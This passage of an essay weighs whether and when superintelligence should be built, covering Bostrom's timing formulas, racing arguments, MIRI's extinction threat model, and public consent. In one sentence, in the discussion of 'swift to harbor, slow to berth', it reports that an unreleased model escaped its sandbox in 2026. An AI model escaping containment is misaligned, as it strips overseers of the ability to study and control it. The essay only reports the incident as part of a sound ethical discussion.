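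A company could also appear to slow down when it hasn't. If it stopped releasing models but kept improving them in private, its public scores would level off while its models' abilities kept growing, perhaps faster than before, since chips that had been serving customers would be free for research. A delay in pretraining can mislead in the same way if the company spends those weeks improving an existing model by other means, or if its new chips were going to arrive late anyway.

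*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing more usefully as moderating when AI systems above a specified level of ability are developed in a given country or worldwide. To tell whether that has happened, researchers would need to compare when each company actually started its training runs with when it had planned to, according to documents written before anyone decided to delay. They would also need records of how each company used its chips in the meantime, and the scores of its best unreleased models on the same tests over time. They would need all this for every company near the frontier, because a delay at one might only change who leads.

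Very little of this information is public. The embedded evaluators could collect much of it, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They will soon have a useful case to examine, because Amodei named a month and a condition in advance. If Anthropic is not satisfied with its security and alignment work in January and extends the delay while a rival pulls ahead, that would be good evidence that its leaders can choose their own pace even when doing so hurts the company. If it starts training before that work is finished, competition is probably determining its pace.

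## Whether anyone should bring it about, and who may decide

If a group could choose whether to bring about the singularity, waiting would mean the deaths of people a superintelligence might have saved, while going ahead might kill everyone. Even a group that weighs these dangers correctly may have no right to decide for the rest of the world.

### The cost of waiting

The case for haste looks strongest if the future could hold an enormous number of people. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. If each of its 10¹³ stars could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would forgo more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers can run human minds, the loss is about 10²⁹ lives per second. A utilitarian, who wants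 the world to contain as much well-being as possible, might conclude that speed matters most.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should accept almost any delay that makes survival more likely, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can change the date only by years or decades. Suppose the future lasts a billion years and is equally good throughout. A year's delay then loses a billionth of its value, while one extra percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth in expectation, as much as ten million years of delay.

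He thought the answer was less clear on a "person-affecting" view, which counts only people who already exist or will exist anyway. Someone who holds this view has to weigh the danger of extinction against the danger that people now alive will die of old age before the technology arrives.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out what that view implies. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately gives people more years than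 never launching it when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 percent.

That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. If people care 3 percent less about each successive year, the limit is 44 percent under Bostrom's formula for discounted life-years. He also notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Allowing for that caution lengthens the optimal wait in his model.

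People can also launch later, once safety research has reduced the risk. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than it raises the risk of dying first. The formula gives these results:

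| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% or less | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Under the model, it is best to launch at once if research progresses very slowly, because most people would die before the risk fell by much. If research is very fast, the best wait is short because the work is soon done.

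### Whether future people count

Suppose a company could launch now with a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, or wait 20 years and reduce the risk to 5 percent. Suppose also that people who survive the launch would live another 1,400 years on average. If only people now alive count, the company should launch now, because that gives them an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years each. If it waits, about 39 percent of them will die before the launch, and the average falls to about 820 years.

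If future people also count and the future would last a billion years, the company should wait. Launching now secures 80 percent of that future, while waiting secures 95 percent of one that is only 20 years shorter.

The two views agree, however, that a short delay can be worthwhile. For the same reduction in risk, people now alive should accept a delay of up to about seven years, while someone who counts future people should accept up to about 158 million years. A one-year delay benefits people now alive if it reduces the risk from 20 percent to 18 percent. If Amodei is right about what an extra year or two of work could achieve, even someone who doesn't care about future generations has good reason to want that delay.

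Counting future people doesn't automatically favour waiting either. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AIs that wiped out humanity could go on to build a civilisation across the galaxies. The future would then keep some of its value, whereas an asteroid might destroy all of it. But even if the AIs' civilisation were worth 90 percent as much as ours, reducing the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent would still justify about 15 million years of delay. The objection defeats the case for waiting only if the AIs' future would be at least about as good as ours, and nobody knows whether such machines would be happy, or even conscious.

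In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and counts Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an example of it. In a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, a critic predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison in favour of speed and forget the assumptions. Bostrom replied that he would not call the person-affecting view correct, and that he had studied it alone because it might be one part of a more complicated ethics. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means nobody should treat the 97 percent as an acceptable level of risk.

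Bostrom suggests moving quickly until AGI exists, then pausing before putting it to wide use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He reasons that researchers will learn fastest once they can study the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. This assumes that developers can keep a finished AGI contained while they study it, which is risky given that an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox in 2026. It also assumes that the leader can pause without being overtaken, though Bostrom puts the leader's advantage at a few months.

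### If we do not, someone worse will

Altman used this argument in 2015 when he proposed that somebody other than Google should build AI first. It combines a prediction about what rivals will do with a moral claim that their behaviour justifies one's own.

A company that builds because it expects a rival to go ahead anyway has to be quite confident in that prediction. Suppose a careful company would run a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and its rival would run a 30 percent risk. If the company builds, the risk is 20 percent. If it abstains, the risk is 30 percent multiplied by the chance that the rival goes ahead, so building is safer only if that chance is above two thirds. With rivals only months behind, the chance may well be that high. But the company also affects that chance, since a rival has more reason to hurry if it sees the company racing.

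*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes this problem among companies competing to copy human brains into computers. If every company acts on the fear that others will go ahead, they create the competition they fear, whereas they would have less reason to fear one another if they all disregarded it. The paper adds that the leading company has a special duty not to intensify such a race.

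Governments can make the same mistake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if China is not planning to build AGI quickly, the United States has no urgent need to race. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the two countries could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because people will see the danger for themselves as AI systems become more capable (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns, however, that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival.

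Even a correct prediction that someone else would do the work may not excuse doing it. In the 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did the work, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same. Yet he finds the excuse hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges actions by their consequences. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on the paper, Glover holds that an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but that actions often make a difference even when they seem not to.

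One reason is that small harms add up. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. He contrasts this with an election, where a single vote either changes the winner or has no effect.

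Building the first superintelligence is like the election, because it either happens or it doesn't, and if a second builder is willing, the first isn't needed. Speeding up the whole field is more like stealing beans. If ten thousand engineers each bring AI forward by an hour, together they take away more than a year that other people could have used to prepare, so none of them can dismiss their own hour as negligible.

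Someone who refuses can also do good that their replacement would not have done. Glover's scientist could do useful research elsewhere, make weapons work a little less respectable among colleagues, and campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Coxon was free to campaign in this way after leaving Anthropic. Glover adds that some effects reinforce themselves, as when people who sell a falling currency give others a reason to sell. Similarly, DeepMind helped prompt the founding of OpenAI, which in turn helped prompt that of Anthropic.

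Some people would refuse to take part whatever the consequences. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that such a refusal may harm other people. He takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners but will free the other nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Glover thinks a visitor who refuses in order to preserve his integrity gives it too much weight.

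A founder who sincerely expects a reckless rival may feel like that visitor, but the visitor knows what will happen if he refuses, while the founder is guessing what a rival will do years from now. The founder may also become very rich by acting on the guess that the rival will go ahead.

### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, partly because so many people were dying every day. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call on countries to enforce a worldwide ban on building it. According to Bostrom, the ban would also cover the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms.

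Yudkowsky still wanted people to live, but he had changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do. In autobiographical essays from 2008, he recalled once assuming that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. He came to believe that a machine could be brilliant at pursuing almost any goal, including one incompatible with human survival. His old argument for developing superintelligence before any weapon that could kill everyone no longer held, because superintelligence would itself be such a weapon.

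MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) sets out the current version of the case against building superintelligence. MIRI argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. It concludes that if anyone builds one with anything like present methods, the expected result is human extinction.

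Good evidence supports the first step. Within a year, programs for the board game Go went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. MIRI adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than brain cells can fire. The goals are more disputed. Geoffrey Hinton, whom MIRI quotes in support, has put the chance of extinction within 20 years at 10 percent and, on another occasion, the danger above 50 percent. Amodei's hopes for an extra year or two make sense only if developers can fix the goals with methods close to today's.

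Much of Yudkowsky's disagreement with the advocates of speed is therefore about facts. If the risk starts at 99 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is about 16 years, even though future generations are left out of the calculation. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best wait is about 35 years. Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky and Soares appear to favour building superintelligence eventually rather than banning it for ever, and that they suggest first creating genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity do it safely.

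Yudkowsky's old objection to bans, that they would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists, still has some force. A worldwide ban is meant to prevent that, but it is much harder to get than a ban in the Western democracies. If he is right that the alternative is near-certain death, even a ban with a small chance of success is worth attempting. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent has much more reason to worry about the harm the attempt might do.

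### Who may take the risk

A surgeon who recommends a dangerous operation still needs the patient's consent. A company that builds superintelligence would be imposing a risk on eight billion people, almost none of whom have agreed to it.

In *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011), the science-fiction writer Charles Stross argued that useful AIs would have no sense of self apart from the people they served, and so would almost certainly not raise their own intelligence. He expected "increasingly solicitous machines" rather than an intelligence explosion of any kind (quoted in Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity*, 2011). He also suggested that there might be reasons to regulate AI research heavily.

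Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute, replied that he and his allies wanted AIs that would improve themselves. He told Stross, "Just because you don't want it doesn't mean that we won't build it." The New Atlantis quotes him as saying that "Governments are not going to stop us" and that if one country shut them down, they would go to another.

Anissimov had the better argument about what might happen. Stross's point about which machines would be useful doesn't show that nobody will build the other kind, since one willing group is enough. But Anissimov gave no reason why his group's wishes should override everyone else's. The New Atlantis compared his attitude to that of the communists, who were also sure of their goal and allowed themselves any means it seemed to require. The comparison is harsh, since Anissimov had only a blog and promised to stay "within reason",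 but the same words would be more worrying from someone with a data centre.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that most writing on the ethics of AGI starts too late, with how to give AGI the right goals, and takes for granted that somebody should build it. The paper holds that being able to build something does not justify building it, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.

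The people who can decide may accept more risk than everyone else should. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept even more. Better safety techniques might fail to reduce the danger if these decision-makers respond by launching sooner.

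Even selfish people wouldn't agree on a launch date. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to launch in about four months, while someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait almost 13 years. Any group that chooses a date is therefore deciding whose lives to put at greater risk.

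### What the public wants

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that people can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. Even if scientists solved every technical problem, they would still need that public support. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement.

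The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent favoured the current course, which the institute described as fast and unregulated. The institute is a campaigning organisation, and different wording might have drawn more support for going ahead, but the gap is so wide that wording is unlikely to explain all of it. The 64 percent also combines people who would accept a safe superintelligence with people who would never accept one. The survey covered only Americans, though a superintelligence built in California would also affect people in countries such as India and Nigeria.

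In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, James O'Sullivan argues that treating superintelligence as the great question of the age gives authority to the people building AI and draws attention away from the harm it already does. *The Stories We Govern By* finds that those who warn of extinction want experts to govern AI and leave little room for democratic debate. It also cites a comparison of government documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable. The criticism about democratic debate doesn't fit the Statement on Superintelligence very well, since public support is one of its two conditions.

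### Why waiting needs consent too

Defenders of building superintelligence can reply that people have rarely consented to new technologies in advance. Nobody held a worldwide vote on the printing press or the car, and if everyone had needed to agree, people would probably have neither. This is a good argument against requiring unanimity, but a weaker defence of launching without any public support. People could regulate cars after seeing their effects, with speed limits, driving tests and seat belts, but they could not regulate superintelligence afterwards if the first one killed everyone.

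They can also reply that waiting harms people who never agreed to wait. By Bostrom's figures, about 62 million people would die during a year's delay, and a superintelligence might have saved some of them. Glover doubts that allowing a foreseeable harm is any better than causing it. Anyone who agrees with him has to count these deaths against waiting, even if a company that waits does not cause them.

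Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. That may be true, but it would be better to ask them. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for them systematically underestimated this reluctance. If relatives misjudge what a patient wants, the head of an AI company is unlikely to do better for millions of strangers.

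A ban would also impose risks. Bostrom lists many ways in which one could go wrong:

- Work could move to less scrupulous countries, or into military programmes that the ban exempts.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the ban ends.
- Governments could build an apparatus of control to enforce it and then keep that power.
- A temporary ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

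He considers a pause by the leading company less dangerous, because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. Such a pause therefore imposes very little on anyone else. A worldwide ban or the launch of a superintelligence would impose a choice on everyone, so supporters of either need more than their own confidence that they are right. People can lift a ban if they regret it, although that would be too late for those who died in the meantime. Nobody could count on reversing a launch, which is a reason to require broader agreement for launching than for waiting.
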